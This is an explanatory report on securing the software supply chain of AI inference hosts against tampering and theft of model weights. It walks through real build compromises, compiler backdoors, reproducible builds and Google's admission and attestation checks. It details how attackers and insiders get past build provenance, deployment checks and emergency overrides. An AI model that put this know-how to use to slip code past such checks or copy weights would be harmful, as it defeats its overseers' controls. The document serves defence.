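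The hackers took care not to break the build, since a failure might have led an engineer to investigate. Their program included several safeguards against build failures, according to CrowdStrike's findings, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* (2021). SolarWinds later found that the hackers had not modified its source repository, according to Channel Futures' *SolarWinds CEO Claims Fewer Customers Impacted by Massive Hack*.

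The company sent out the harmful updates between March and June 2020 and learned of the backdoor only that December. About 18,000 of its 300,000 customers downloaded an affected version, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The company estimates that the hackers used the backdoor against fewer than 100 of them.

Provenance alone would probably not have exposed the attack. The platform fetched the right revision from the right repository, and the hackers made their change afterwards, so an accurate record of the inputs would have looked normal. Level 3's isolation would have been more useful, because a program left on one build machine should not survive into the next build. But it would not have helped if the hackers had controlled the system that creates the build machines. The main argument for independent rebuilding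 is that another company building the same source would have got a different output.

### Compromised build services, 2025 and 2026

Since SolarWinds, attackers have found easier ways to compromise builds. Many of the largest attacks of 2025 and 2026 involved GitHub Actions (GitHub's build and automation service) and two public package registries, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. PyPI matters most to an AI developer because much of the software that serves models is written in Python.

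In March 2025 attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used in their automated workflows. They moved its version labels to a harmful revision, so projects that requested the add-on by label ran the harmful code at their next build. The code copied passwords and keys from the build machine's memory into the build log, which anyone could read if the project was public. Projects that specified a safe revision by its hash kept running the old code. Checking a project's provenance would not have revealed the attack, because the project's own source, branch and builder were all as expected.

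The Shai-Hulud worm, a program that spreads by itself, appeared that September and infected more than 500 npm packages. It searched infected machines for the tokens that let maintainers publish packages, then used them to publish infected versions of the same maintainers' other packages. A larger wave followed in November. Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2* reports that the worm published under the victims' own accounts in these early waves. Provenance could have helped, since someone publishing from an infected laptop cannot produce a signed record from the project's official build platform. But most npm packages had no provenance, so few users could insist on it.

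On 11 May 2026 a new version of the worm defeated that check too. It began with TanStack, a popular set of libraries for building websites, and published 84 harmful versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to VentureBeat. Within 48 hours it had reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI, including packages from the AI company Mistral.

The harmful TanStack packages all had provenance with valid signatures. SLSA (2026) explains how the attackers obtained it. They proposed a change from outside the project, and a badly configured workflow ran their code with the project's own permissions before anyone had approved it. Their code put altered files in a cache that the official release build also used. The release build loaded these files, which searched the build machine's memory for a short-lived login token. The attackers could use this token to publish to npm and to have Sigstore, the free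 signing service, certify the packages as TanStack's. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its main branch and its release workflow.

VentureBeat and others described this provenance as Level 3, but according to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A Level 3 platform must stop builds from planting files in each other's caches or reaching the signing identity, and the attackers had done both. The attack is therefore good evidence that isolating builds is valuable. It also shows that an assessor should examine the platform before accepting a level someone else has assigned to its provenance.

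The two release builds that published the harmful packages both failed because a test detected a problem, but by then the packages were already public. The provenance did not include this clue, and standard verification tools do not check how a build ended. The invented developer could have its control plane discard the output of any failed build and alert someone if an image from a failed build appeared anywhere.

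SLSA notes that to reach Level 3 on GitHub, projects have to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own. This prevents individual authors from changing the build steps, but whoever controls the shared workflow can affect every project that uses it. If the invented developer adopted this arrangement, its shared build instructions would need the strictest review rules in the company.

*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, by GitHub engineers Ose and Steindler (2026), describes several months of changes to make such attacks harder. The attacks continued, mostly with stolen credentials. Underhill (2026) reports in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* that in August, credential-stealing malware spread from a single compromised GitHub account to hundreds of packages.

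October's attack on LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to send requests to different AI models, came closer to serving software. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers used a leaked master key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens and take over the project's release process. They released a version on PyPI that stole credentials and installed a backdoor. According to Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026), they used the stolen tokens both to submit the harmful packages and to approve them.

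In November an attacker used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to plant a program that steals secrets from builds, and it ran in at least 1,806 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). The attack affected many more repositories than that, and *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that some belonged to Uber. The program also took cloud service credentials, according to *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026).

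None of these attacks is known to have exposed model weights through an inference host, but they show that a build environment is a poor place to keep anything valuable. The invented developer's build machines should hold no credentials for publishing images, signing them or reading the weights, because a compromised library could steal any credentials stored there.

### Hermetic builds and pinned dependencies

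A developer can also restrict what enters the build. The build instructions identify a pinned dependency by its hash, so the build fails if the file has changed. A version label gives no such guarantee, as the tj-actions compromise showed. Docker's *SLSA definitions* describes provenance that records the hash of each base image, even if the instructions identified the image by label. Investigators can use this record to find out which version the build used, but only pinning fixes the version in advance.

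A hermetic build uses only the inputs its instructions declare and usually runs without network access. The control plane fetches the pinned files beforehand and places them in the build environment. Without network access, a harmful library cannot download more code or send stolen secrets to an outside server, although it could still write them to the build log. Fixed inputs also make it much easier to repeat a build elsewhere and compare results.

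Together, these measures put dependencies under code review. The list of hashes is a file in the repository, so nobody can introduce a new version of a library without a reviewed change. But if the reviewers approve a harmful release, every build will include it until someone changes the pin.

An early draft of SLSA required pinned dependencies and hermetic builds at Level 4. The current version requires neither, even at Level 3, because hermetic builds need substantial changes to the platform and to each project's instructions. The invented developer would have to set these requirements itself.

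The changes are especially laborious for machine-learning software. Some Python packages run a script during installation that detects the accelerator and downloads a matching compiled file. Without a network the script fails, so an engineer has to identify the file it would have downloaded, pin it and rewrite the build instructions. The engineer can instead compile the package from source, which can take hours. The accelerator libraries alone often come to several gigabytes, and the developer has to keep every version it might need for a later build.

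Serving software that compiles accelerator kernels on the host causes a bigger problem, because that compilation happens after the build and outside its protections. The developer can instead compile the kernels in advance for each type of accelerator it uses, but this makes its images larger and gives engineers less freedom to adjust the kernels to incoming requests. Some software also tries several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, so the build environment needs an accelerator of the right type. These drawbacks seem acceptable for inference hosts but would be much harder to justify for research machines, where engineers try new libraries every day.

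Reviewing updates is continuing work. Suppose the invented developer's image contains 400 outside packages and each publishes one new version a month. If two people each spend half an hour reviewing every update, the reviews take 400 hours a month, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. These figures are illustrative, and half an hour is not enough to find a well-hidden backdoor. The developer could reduce the work by removing unneeded packages and skipping releases that contain no security fix or useful feature.

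The developer could also wait a week or two before adopting a new release. Researchers were tracking the May 2026 worm within two days, so a developer that waited would have avoided those packages. Waiting would not have helped against the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about a month, or SolarWinds' altered updates, which went unnoticed for about nine months. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer. An attacker could disguise a harmful release as an urgent fix, so the developer should assign its most experienced reviewers to any update that skips the wait.

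## Rebuilding the image independently

Even with isolated builds, one of the hypothetical developer's four build-platform administrators might be able to add code to an image. The developer can guard against this by building the same source on a second builder, run by different administrators, and comparing the hashes of the two images. If one administrator has altered an image, the hashes differ and the signing service refuses to sign it. The SolarWinds attackers would have had to make the same change on both builders to escape notice.

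### Reproducible and verified reproducible builds

The comparison works only if builders who change nothing get identical output. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the usual definition, that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical files. Levsen works on Debian, a Linux distribution common on servers, and on the Reproducible Builds project, which Debian members launched in 2015 (Malka and Engelen, 2026, *Lila*).

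SLSA distinguishes a reproducible build from a verified reproducible one, in which two or more independent platforms have run the build and produced the same result. A reproducible build that the developer runs only once makes debugging easier and improves caching, but an administrator can still tamper with it unnoticed. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) adds that users benefit only when package managers or app stores act on the verifiers' findings.

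Repro-threshold, an experimental add-on for Debian described in Reproducible Builds' June 2026 report, does act on them. Before installing a package, it asks two independent rebuilders for signed statements that they obtained the same file, so the rebuilders form a quorum much as key custodians do. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding services for Debian and wants more people to run them, asking "do you really want to put all your trust in me???"

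Rebuilders also need to compare their result with the file that users download. A laboratory can build a package twice, get identical results and conclude that the package is reproducible, while the copy on the download server comes from a compromised machine. Reproducible Builds' May 2026 report therefore stresses rebuilding the distributed files, since no other comparison can show whether the official build system is compromised. Likewise, the invented developer must compare the second builder's hash with the hash of the exact image it is about to sign.

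### Why untouched builds differ

Most builds record accidental details of the machine and the moment.

| Cause | What happens | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into a file | Use the date of the source revision |
| File order | Machines list the same files in different orders, and the build packs them as listed | Sort the files by name |
| Paths and names | The output contains the build folder, user or machine name | Replace them with fixed values |
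| Parallelism | Many tasks run at once, and the output follows the order in which they finish | Sort the results before writing them |
| Random values | The build draws new random numbers each time | Store the starting value with the source |
| Embedded signatures | The build signs part of its output with a new key | Sign separately and attach the signatures later |

The Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* gives fixes for most of these differences between builds. The kernel can store timestamps in three places, including its version string, and one setting replaces the current time with a fixed date. Other settings replace the user and machine names, and a compiler option removes the build folder's path from debugging information.

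Suppose the invented developer's two builders compile the same revision of its serving software. The values below are invented and the hashes shortened.

| | Builder A | Builder B |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the output | 1 December, 09:14 | 1 December, 16:40 |
| Folder in the output | /home/ci/serving | /srv/rebuild/serving |
| Original hash | 91c4... | e07b... |
| Hash with a fixed time | 5d2a... | c8f6... |
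| Hash with a fixed time and folder | 3ab9... | 3ab9... |

After the engineers fix the time, only the folder differs, but the hashes do not show that. To find the remaining difference, they use diffoscope, which unpacks both files and compares their contents.

By default, a kernel build that signs its drivers generates a temporary key each time, so no two builds match. Giving both builders the same private key would solve this but make the key much easier to steal. The kernel documentation instead suggests building the drivers unsigned, signing them separately and attaching the signatures in a second build. This lets the invented developer keep its signing key in its HSM. Engineers should not try to make the signing step itself deterministic without expert help, since naive methods can reveal the private key, as the security researcher David A. Wheeler warned on the project's mailing list.

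Speed optimisations can also make two builds differ. Some compilers run a program, measure which parts are busiest and optimise those, but the measurements vary from run to run. Debian's reproducibility tests had skipped this step for the GCC compiler. According to the project's report, a contributor switched it back on in May 2026 because the results had looked better than they should. Accelerator kernels pose a similar problem when the build tries several versions and keeps the fastest, because two machines may end up with different versions. The developer can save the measurements or the choice in its repository for both builders to use.

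### Ken Thompson's compiler attack

Two builders can produce the same harmful image if both use the same compromised compiler. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how a compiler could be compromised without any trace in its source code. His example was the C compiler, which is itself written in C.

The attack works because a compiler can pass on information its source no longer contains. Thompson's harmless example was a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab character. A programmer first writes into the compiler's source that \v means character number 11, and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number 11 in the source with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v to 11.

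Thompson's attack uses the same effect:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler processes the Unix login program, it adds a backdoor that accepts a second password.
2. The attacker adds another rule. When the compiler processes its own source, it inserts both rules. This is possible because a program can contain the instructions for reproducing part of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
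4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source. Anyone who later compiles the clean source with the official compiler gets another compromised compiler.

Reviewers would find nothing wrong in the source code of either program. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level scrutiny protects users from untrusted code, and noted that an attacker could use an assembler, a loader or even microcode in the same way. In the invented developer's case, the compiler might recognise the serving software and add code that copies the weights, and both builders would then produce the same harmful image.

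### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler developed a way to detect Thompson's attack using a second compiler. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a formal proof of the method and demonstrates it on the Tiny C Compiler, Lisp and GCC.

Let A be the compiler program under suspicion, s its published source, and T an unrelated compiler. Write X(s) for the program that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, the steps are:

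1. Check that A reproduces itself: A(s) = A.
2. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler: B = T(s).
3. Compile the source again with the result: C = B(s).
4. Check that C and A are identical, bit for bit.

B will usually differ from A, because T translates source into machine code in its own way. But if A is clean, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they behave the same and should turn s into identical files. C should then equal A. If A contains hidden rules that are absent from s, T should not add them to B. C will then lack the rules and differ from A.

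The method works only if T contains no hidden code that affects how it compiles s, though T may have other flaws, or even backdoors aimed at other programs. T must also compile s correctly, and the compiler's output must be deterministic, or a timestamp could cause a false alarm. The operating system and the program that compares the files must not falsify the result. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways, which is much harder if they come from different organisations and share little history.

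A match in diverse double-compiling shows that a compiler corresponds to its source, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor in the source, so someone still has to review the source. The developer should check each new compiler version this way, then install the checked compiler on both builders, because images built with different compilers would never match.

### Building up from a tiny seed

Bootstrapping goes further by not relying on an existing compiler, so a backdoor in one can't carry over into the new build. Engineers start with a program of a few hundred bytes, small enough for a person to check by hand. They use it to build a simple assembler, use that to build a basic compiler, and continue until they can build a modern one. Everything after that first program is built from source that people can read.

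Another starting point is an ordinary command shell. *Reproducible Builds' February 2026 report* describes pnut, a C compiler by Laurent Huberdeau that can build itself and the Tiny C Compiler from any standard Unix-style shell and readable source. Several independent shells exist, so someone could repeat the process with each and compare the results.

A comment on Hacker News (2026) reports that StageX, a Linux distribution, builds everything from such a seed and requires several maintainers to reproduce each result on their own hardware. One comment is weak evidence, but the arrangement would address both a compromised compiler and a dishonest build administrator.

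The drawback is the amount of source to review. Reproducible Builds' *2025-08* lists a scheduled talk on how people could review the sources of live-bootstrap, one of these projects. The chain also still runs on a processor whose microcode could be compromised. For a developer mainly worried about its own administrators, diverse double-compiling seems the better first step because it requires much less change to the build.

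### How much software is reproducible

In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian would block new packages from its testing version if rebuilders could not reproduce them. Debian would also block updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers later explained that maintainers could request exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. Levsen expects that making all 42,000 source packages reproducible on all eight processor types Debian supports will take a few more years.

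Other distributions are moving in the same direction. Fedora planned to expect packages to be reproducible but deferred the change to version 44, according to Reproducible Builds' September 2025 report. Engineers have added reproducibility checks to openSUSE's build service, according to Reproducible Builds' April 2026 report.

Researchers have also examined software outside these distributions. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann studied ten years of packages in Nix, a system designed for repeatable builds. Nanni, Malka and colleagues rebuilt Android apps from F-Droid, an open-source app store. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, studied 12,180 popular releases from the Python registry PyPI. Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub projects with build instructions for container images.

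| Software | Share of rebuilds that match exactly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, "forky" | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian's current release, "trixie" | 95.6% | Levsen |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | Levsen |
| Nix packages, 2024 | Up to 93% | Reproducible Builds |
| F-Droid apps that had matched before | 94% of those that still build | Reproducible Builds' July 2026 report |
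| Popular Python releases | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the tool | Dietrich and colleagues |
| Container images that build | 2.7%, or 21.3% after changes to the build setup | Reproducible Builds |

The Debian figures are for ordinary x86 servers in May 2026. They compare the packages Debian distributes with copies rebuilt using its record of the original build environment. A stricter test, which varies the environment, gives 95.4 percent for forky. The low figure for security updates comes from a small group of packages, of which only 15 failed, but a developer is likely to install those updates in a hurry.

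If the invented developer's 400 outside packages matched at Debian's rate of 97.2 percent, about 11 would fail. At Python's rate of 15.4 percent, about 338 would fail. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) points out that even one component that is not reproducible breaks the guarantee for the whole chain.

These rates are probably too pessimistic for a developer comparing its own builders. The Python researchers tried to match files that other people had built on other machines. The hypothetical developer can compile the packages from source on both of its builders, with the same tools and settings. This does not verify PyPI's files, but the developer no longer needs them.

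Another option is to accept files that differ only in harmless ways. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a tool that applies fixed rules to discard such differences. Among Python rebuilds whose source matched, it classified 60.2 or 78.9 percent as equivalent, depending on the rebuilding tool. The method is useful for checking outside packages, but a rule that discards too much could hide a backdoor, so the developer should insist on identical bits for its final image.

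In the F-Droid study, only 83 percent of the 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced could still be built. Most of the failures occurred because dependencies had disappeared. A developer that wants to be able to investigate an old image after a suspected theft must therefore keep every library, compiler and build tool used to build it.

Firmware can be reproducible when its source is open. OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, now has a public page showing verification rebuilds of its packages and complete firmware images, according to the project's July report. Server and accelerator firmware rarely comes with the source code needed for such a check.

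### Why SLSA does not require independent rebuilding

SLSA accepts verified reproducible builds as one way to meet its Build requirements but does not insist on them. It has several reasons.

Rebuilding does not address threats from source code, dependencies or distribution. If a reviewer approves a harmful change, both builders will compile it. The xz backdoor would also have passed, because both builders would have used the same altered release package. Tools such as VCAligner, from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, can help by matching released Python source packages to the repository revisions they came from and showing which files were added or altered, though someone still has to judge the differences.

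Rebuilders may also share a flaw. SLSA gives the example of several rebuilders that run the same pipeline software. If a specially written build request can compromise that software, an attacker can send the request to all of them.

Some builds are also hard to make reproducible. Closed-source companies would have to either show their code to outside rebuilders, which many would refuse to do, or develop several independent builders of their own, which SLSA describes as "likely prohibitively expensive".

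The cost objection is weaker for a large AI developer than for most companies. The developer needs protection against its own build-platform administrators, which two internal builders under different administrators can provide, and it does not need the public to verify its serving software. DevGuard, a security software project, already does something similar. It builds its container images on both GitHub Actions and a German government GitLab platform, then compares the hashes, according to a paper by Bastin and Galowicz that the June report summarises. They argue that this protects against build tampering better than provenance alone.

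Hardware could also reduce the need to show source to outsiders. Kettle, Arko and Asad's system builds software inside a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host. The processor signs a report covering the virtual machine and the provenance, and the source can arrive encrypted so the host cannot read it. A developer could put its second builder on another company's machines without giving that company its code. The developer would have to trust the processor maker instead, and the protection would be only as good as the processor's isolation.

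### Two builders inside one company

The benefit depends on how separate the builders really are. Suppose each administrator has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, and any one of them can alter an image on their own platform. With four administrators, the chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9 percent

If a second platform has four different administrators, an attacker needs at least one from each:

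0.039² = 0.16 percent, or about 1 in 640

If one more person can administer both platforms, for example through the company's login system, the chance rises to about 1.2 percent, or 1 in 87. One shared administrator therefore removes most of the benefit, and having the same four people run both platforms removes all of it. These figures are illustrative.

To get close to the better figure, the developer would have to separate several things:

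- **People and accounts.** No administrator of one builder should have access to the other or be able to reset passwords for its administrators. The two teams should also have different managers.
- **Machines.** The builders should run in separate cloud accounts, and preferably with different providers, so that one provider employee cannot alter both.
- **Pipeline software.** Different control software on each builder protects against the shared flaw that SLSA describes. The compiler and libraries must still be the same, so the developer has to check those separately.
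- **Inputs.** Each builder should fetch the source and dependencies itself and check their hashes. If the source system's staff sent a harmful version to only one builder, the results would then differ.
- **Comparison.** Each builder should sign its result with its own key, and the HSM that signs images should require matching statements from both. Otherwise, whoever runs the comparison could approve a bad image alone.

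The developer also needs a rule for mismatches. If harmless ones are common, engineers will get used to overriding them, and could override one caused by an attacker. Overrides should require the same quorum as the root signing key, even during an outage. Rebuilding in parallel need not delay a release much, but investigating a mismatch might.

The invented developer might hire four more administrators and two engineers to keep the builds reproducible, at $400,000 each, or $2.4 million a year. If a complete build costs $1,000 in computing time and the developer makes three a week, the second builder would add $156,000 a year. Renting the developer's 40,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each would cost about $700 million a year. On these figures, independent rebuilding would add less than half a percent to that cost, which seems affordable for protecting the weights.

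### What the developer cannot rebuild

Five of the twelve parts in the developer's inventory usually come from suppliers without source code: the microcode, server firmware, network card firmware, accelerator firmware and hypervisor. The developer can rebuild the open part of NVIDIA's driver, but not most of the libraries that accompany it. The NVIDIA tool that produces final machine code for accelerator kernels is also closed, so the developer cannot check it with diverse double-compiling. Two builders using that tool would get matching results even if it inserted a backdoor.

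Published reproducibility figures can be misleading for closed firmware. Debian's rebuilding service covers its closed firmware packages, but these often just contain a file from the manufacturer. Reproducing such a package shows that Debian copied the file correctly, but not that the manufacturer built it from harmless source code.

The developer can check that its copy matches the one the supplier gives other customers, which would reveal a version made only for its hosts. It can also ask suppliers to run two independent builders, or to let an auditor rebuild the firmware at their premises. Large customers have the best chance of getting these terms into a contract before they buy the hardware. Without such an arrangement, a single build administrator at the accelerator maker might be able to change code that runs beside the weights on all 5,000 hosts, and the developer's second builder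 would not detect it.

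## Checking images before they run

Review, isolated builds and independent rebuilding protect the weights only if the machines that hold the weights block software that has not gone through those steps. Otherwise, an engineer with permission to start programs in a data centre could run an image built on a laptop. A developer can prevent this with an admission check, which examines each request to run software and rejects any that does not meet a set policy.

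The best-documented admission check is Google's Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg assigns programs to Google's machines. It launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). When Google first described BAB publicly in December 2019, it said its services had previously trusted a program's identity, and therefore everyone who could run programs under it, but now trusted specific reviewed code that nobody can change without approval.

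### Four steps and a policy

Google's description of BAB, last updated in May 2024, sets out four steps that software normally goes through:

1. **Code review.** Most of Google's source code is in one repository. At least one engineer other than the author must approve each change, and so must the owners of the system it affects.
2. **Verifiable build.** An isolated build system compiles the code and signs provenance for the result.
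3. **Container.** The result goes into a container image, which Borg runs as a job. The job's configuration lists its images and the settings they start with.
4. **Service identity.** Each job runs under the identity of a service, and other services use that identity to decide which data the job may have. Only the employees responsible for a service can start or change jobs under its identity.

Every service on Borg must have a BAB policy, which defines the code and configuration that may run under its identity. Because the policy belongs to the identity, the same program can face strict rules where it reads users' data and looser ones in a test. By default, a policy has three requirements:

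- The code must be auditable, so that Google can use the provenance to trace an image back to source code that people can read. Google keeps this source for at least 18 months, even if nobody submitted it to the main repository.
- The code must be submitted, so the build has to use a specified location in the repository. Google says that submission "generally implies" a code review.
- The configuration must be submitted too. Nobody can change a setting or a command-line option at deployment without the same review as for code.

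The first requirement lets investigators read exactly what ran, even if someone later deletes it from the repository. Eighteen months would have been just enough in the SolarWinds case, where the company learned of the backdoor about 14 months after the attackers' first test code reached customers. An AI developer can easily keep source code for several years, since it takes up very little space compared with the weights.

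A policy change is a code change that someone else must review, so a deployment-policy owner can't loosen the rules alone. But a busy colleague on the same team might approve the change without much thought. The invented developer could also require its central security team to approve policy changes for any identity that can read weights.

### One deployment request

Suppose the invented developer has built its own version of BAB. Its serving software runs under an identity called "weights-serving", the only one that can fetch the weights from storage. An engineer who maintains the service has built an unreviewed version of the software from a personal branch, and this version copies the weights to an outside address.

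1. The engineer sends a deployment request to the cluster's central controller, which at Google is called Borg Prime. The request lists the image, its settings and the identity "weights-serving".
2. The engineer is one of the few people who may run jobs under this identity, so an ordinary permission check would let the request through.
3. The controller also consults BAB, which compares the image's provenance and the job's configuration with the policy for "weights-serving".
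4. The provenance lists a personal branch, but the policy accepts only "main", so the request fails.
5. The controller does not start the job or issue it any credentials.

If the request had passed, Borg Prime would have given the job a certificate for ALTS, the system Google's services use to prove their identity to one another. The job would have presented this certificate when requesting the weights. Linking the check to the certificate is the most valuable part of the design, because a program the engineer started another way would have no certificate, and the storage service would refuse its request.

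This check stops an author acting alone. It also stops a key custodian who signs an image by hand, because that image has no provenance from the official builder. The check applies to an AI agent that deploys software too, since Google checks requests from automated services as well as employees. But it does not stop a build-platform administrator who can produce false provenance, or an author whose harmful change has passed review. The people who run BAB are another concern. Google says it controls the systems that enforce BAB with "strict automated requirements and additional manual controls", but gives no details.

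### Exceptions and the emergency override

Google acknowledges several gaps. Services without access to sensitive data may have a looser policy or one that turns BAB off. Other services may too in rare cases, with an approved exception. A service with an adequate justification can also opt out of blocking at deployment, and BAB then only monitors its jobs.

Outside code gets less scrutiny too. When engineers import an open-source change, Google checks that it is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version. But Google often doesn't have the same review controls for each change outside developers made as for its own code. The harmful xz releases were the latest versions when they came out, so checking the version alone would not have kept them out.

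The emergency override is the most direct way around BAB. During an outage, Google's first priority is to restore the service, which may mean running code that nobody has reviewed or built verifiably. To run such code, an engineer sets an emergency flag and submits a justification. BAB then logs the job's details and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the identity. Engineers can also use the override if BAB itself fails and would otherwise block every deployment.

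Google does not mention requiring a second person to approve an override in advance. The log and notifications are therefore mainly a deterrent, and a determined thief may ignore them.

An AI developer can make its override of these checks much narrower. It can fix most outages that follow a release by returning to the previous image, which has already passed every check, so it can keep the last few good images ready to run. Unreviewed code could run only if two people outside the service's team approved it. This requirement would sometimes prolong an outage, but a longer outage does less harm than a theft of weights, which the developer cannot reverse.

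### When an alert comes too late

After jobs start, BAB continues to check them at least once a day against the latest version of their policy, and it looks for jobs that used the emergency override. If a job does not comply, BAB notifies the service's owners, who decide what to do. These checks are useful when Google tightens a policy after discovering a flaw, because they show which jobs still run the old code. They are much less useful against theft, particularly if the thief is one of the owners.

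The time to copy the invented developer's weights depends on how fast a host can send data. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 10 gigabits per second the copy takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If a theft takes t hours and starts at a random time between daily checks, the chance that it finishes before the next check is 1 − t/24. The last column assumes someone receives an alert at once and cuts the host off 30 minutes later. These figures are illustrative.

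| Sending speed | Time to copy 1 TB | Chance of finishing before a daily check | Amount copied in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 99.9% | All of it |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 99% | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 91% | 225 GB |
| 0.1 gigabits per second | 22 hours | 7% | 22.5 GB |

At the speeds common in data centres, a daily check would almost never catch a theft of the weights in progress, and even an immediate alert would come too late. Alerts help only if something else slows the copying. Any software that can read the weights should therefore have to pass a check before it can run.

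Google's experience also favours blocking, though for reasons unrelated to theft. It first introduced Binary Authorization in a monitoring mode that recorded violations without stopping them. Lees and Chuvakin report that the operations team therefore spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically monitors only briefly to check that the rules are correct, then enforces them.

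The invented developer could go further than Google and have its daily check stop hosts that no longer comply. A mistake in a policy could then shut down all 5,000 hosts at once. Restarting a few dozen hosts at a time with a compliant image, and pausing if they fail, would avoid most of that risk.

### Machine-learning research and the weights

The exception that matters most for model weights is for iterative development of machine-learning code, which Google says does not lend itself well to human review before deployment. Google instead uses "alternative controls that compensate for human review", which it does not describe.

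Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains why model training fits BAB badly. Training often involves a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. It may run across several systems, and it relies on specialised hardware that is hard to isolate. Because training runs are long and expensive, many training libraries let engineers add new code or data to a job that is already running. An admission check examines only what a job contains when it starts, so it can't assess code that engineers add later.

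Reviewing every experiment would also be slow. A researcher may change a few lines, run them for ten minutes, look at the result and change them again, dozens of times a day. If each change needed a second person's approval, researchers would either lose much of their working time or approve one another's changes without reading them.

Research code often handles the weights directly. A training job regularly saves a complete copy of them so that it can resume after a failure. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, and research into a model's internal workings both start by loading the weights. If a developer applied strict checks to its inference hosts but let researchers run unreviewed code on the same weights elsewhere, an insider would choose the research machines.

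Chaudhuri and colleagues deal mainly with tampering and leave confidentiality to another paper. They describe how Google is starting to sign provenance for its models so that an insider cannot overwrite the weights undetected. Signing does not stop an insider from copying the weights.

A better rule for the invented developer would depend on what a job can read rather than on the kind of work it does. Researchers could run unreviewed code on small models whose theft would matter little. To work with the full model, they would send requests to a reviewed service that holds the weights and returns only results, such as answers or selected measurements. RAND observes that few tasks require free access to a full copy, which suggests that this arrangement would cover most work. The training runs that produce the full model would still need direct access, but they are few and last for weeks, so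 spending a day reviewing their code beforehand would add little delay. The developer would also have to disable the features that add code to a running job.

### Checking the machine beneath the job

BAB governs jobs but doesn't check the machines they run on. If an insider started a machine with an altered kernel, Borg could send it an approved serving job, and the kernel could copy the weights. Google therefore checks each machine separately before giving it work.

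This check begins with Titan, a small security chip that Google designed. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes how the chip sits between a processor and the flash memory that stores its boot firmware. When the power comes on, Titan holds the processor in reset while testing itself and verifying its own firmware. It then checks the signature on the processor's firmware and, if it is valid, lets the processor start. Titan makes the same check whenever someone updates that firmware, so an insider cannot write an unsigned version to the flash memory. Google can pair a Titan chip with a server's main processor, its board management controller or a machine-learning accelerator. Google signs Titan's own firmware with a key in an offline HSM, and using that key requires a quorum.

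Unsigned firmware therefore never runs. An unapproved kernel or an old firmware version with a valid signature might start, but the machine could not then use its credentials. According to Google's account of boot integrity, each production machine has its own private key and certificate, and other machines check the certificate before exchanging traffic with it. The machine stores its private key encrypted, and Titan decrypts it only if the measurements taken during start-up match the approved firmware and kernel, a method called sealing.

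For example, suppose Google finds a flaw in kernel A and replaces it with kernel B:

1. The system that manages the machines starts the update and tells the credential system which versions the machine should run.
2. The credential system asks the machine's Titan chip for an encryption key that works only if the machine has started those versions.
3. The credential system compares the conditions on that key with the versions it expects. If they match, it issues a new credential, encrypts it with the key and stores it on the machine's disk. Google also revokes the old credential.
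4. If the machine's next measured boot shows that it has started kernel B, Titan decrypts the credential.

A machine that starts kernel A, or a kernel altered by an insider, cannot decrypt the new credential, so it cannot join its cluster or receive jobs until an automatic repair installs the right version.

Titan's firmware could have flaws too, so its hardware uses keys with version numbers. Firmware of version x can obtain only the keys for versions up to x. If version 8 fixes a serious flaw, Google seals new credentials with a version 8 key, which a chip running version 7 cannot decrypt.

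Many servers now contain several processors that start separately, such as those on network cards. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes a further check for these servers. Before assigning work, the job scheduler requests remote attestation from each chip that measures part of the machine, sending a new random number each time so that nobody can replay an old answer. It compares the results with a signed policy for that machine. If they match, the machine receives the job and its short-lived credentials.

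If a machine fails this check, Google stops using it for customers' jobs and tries to reinstall its software automatically. Most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, so Google also halts a rollout if failures start to rise. This works efficiently for a large fleet, but engineers who see many harmless failures may overlook one caused by an attack. Reinstalling the software could also destroy the evidence, so an AI developer should first save a copy of the failed machine's disk, at least for hosts that hold weights.

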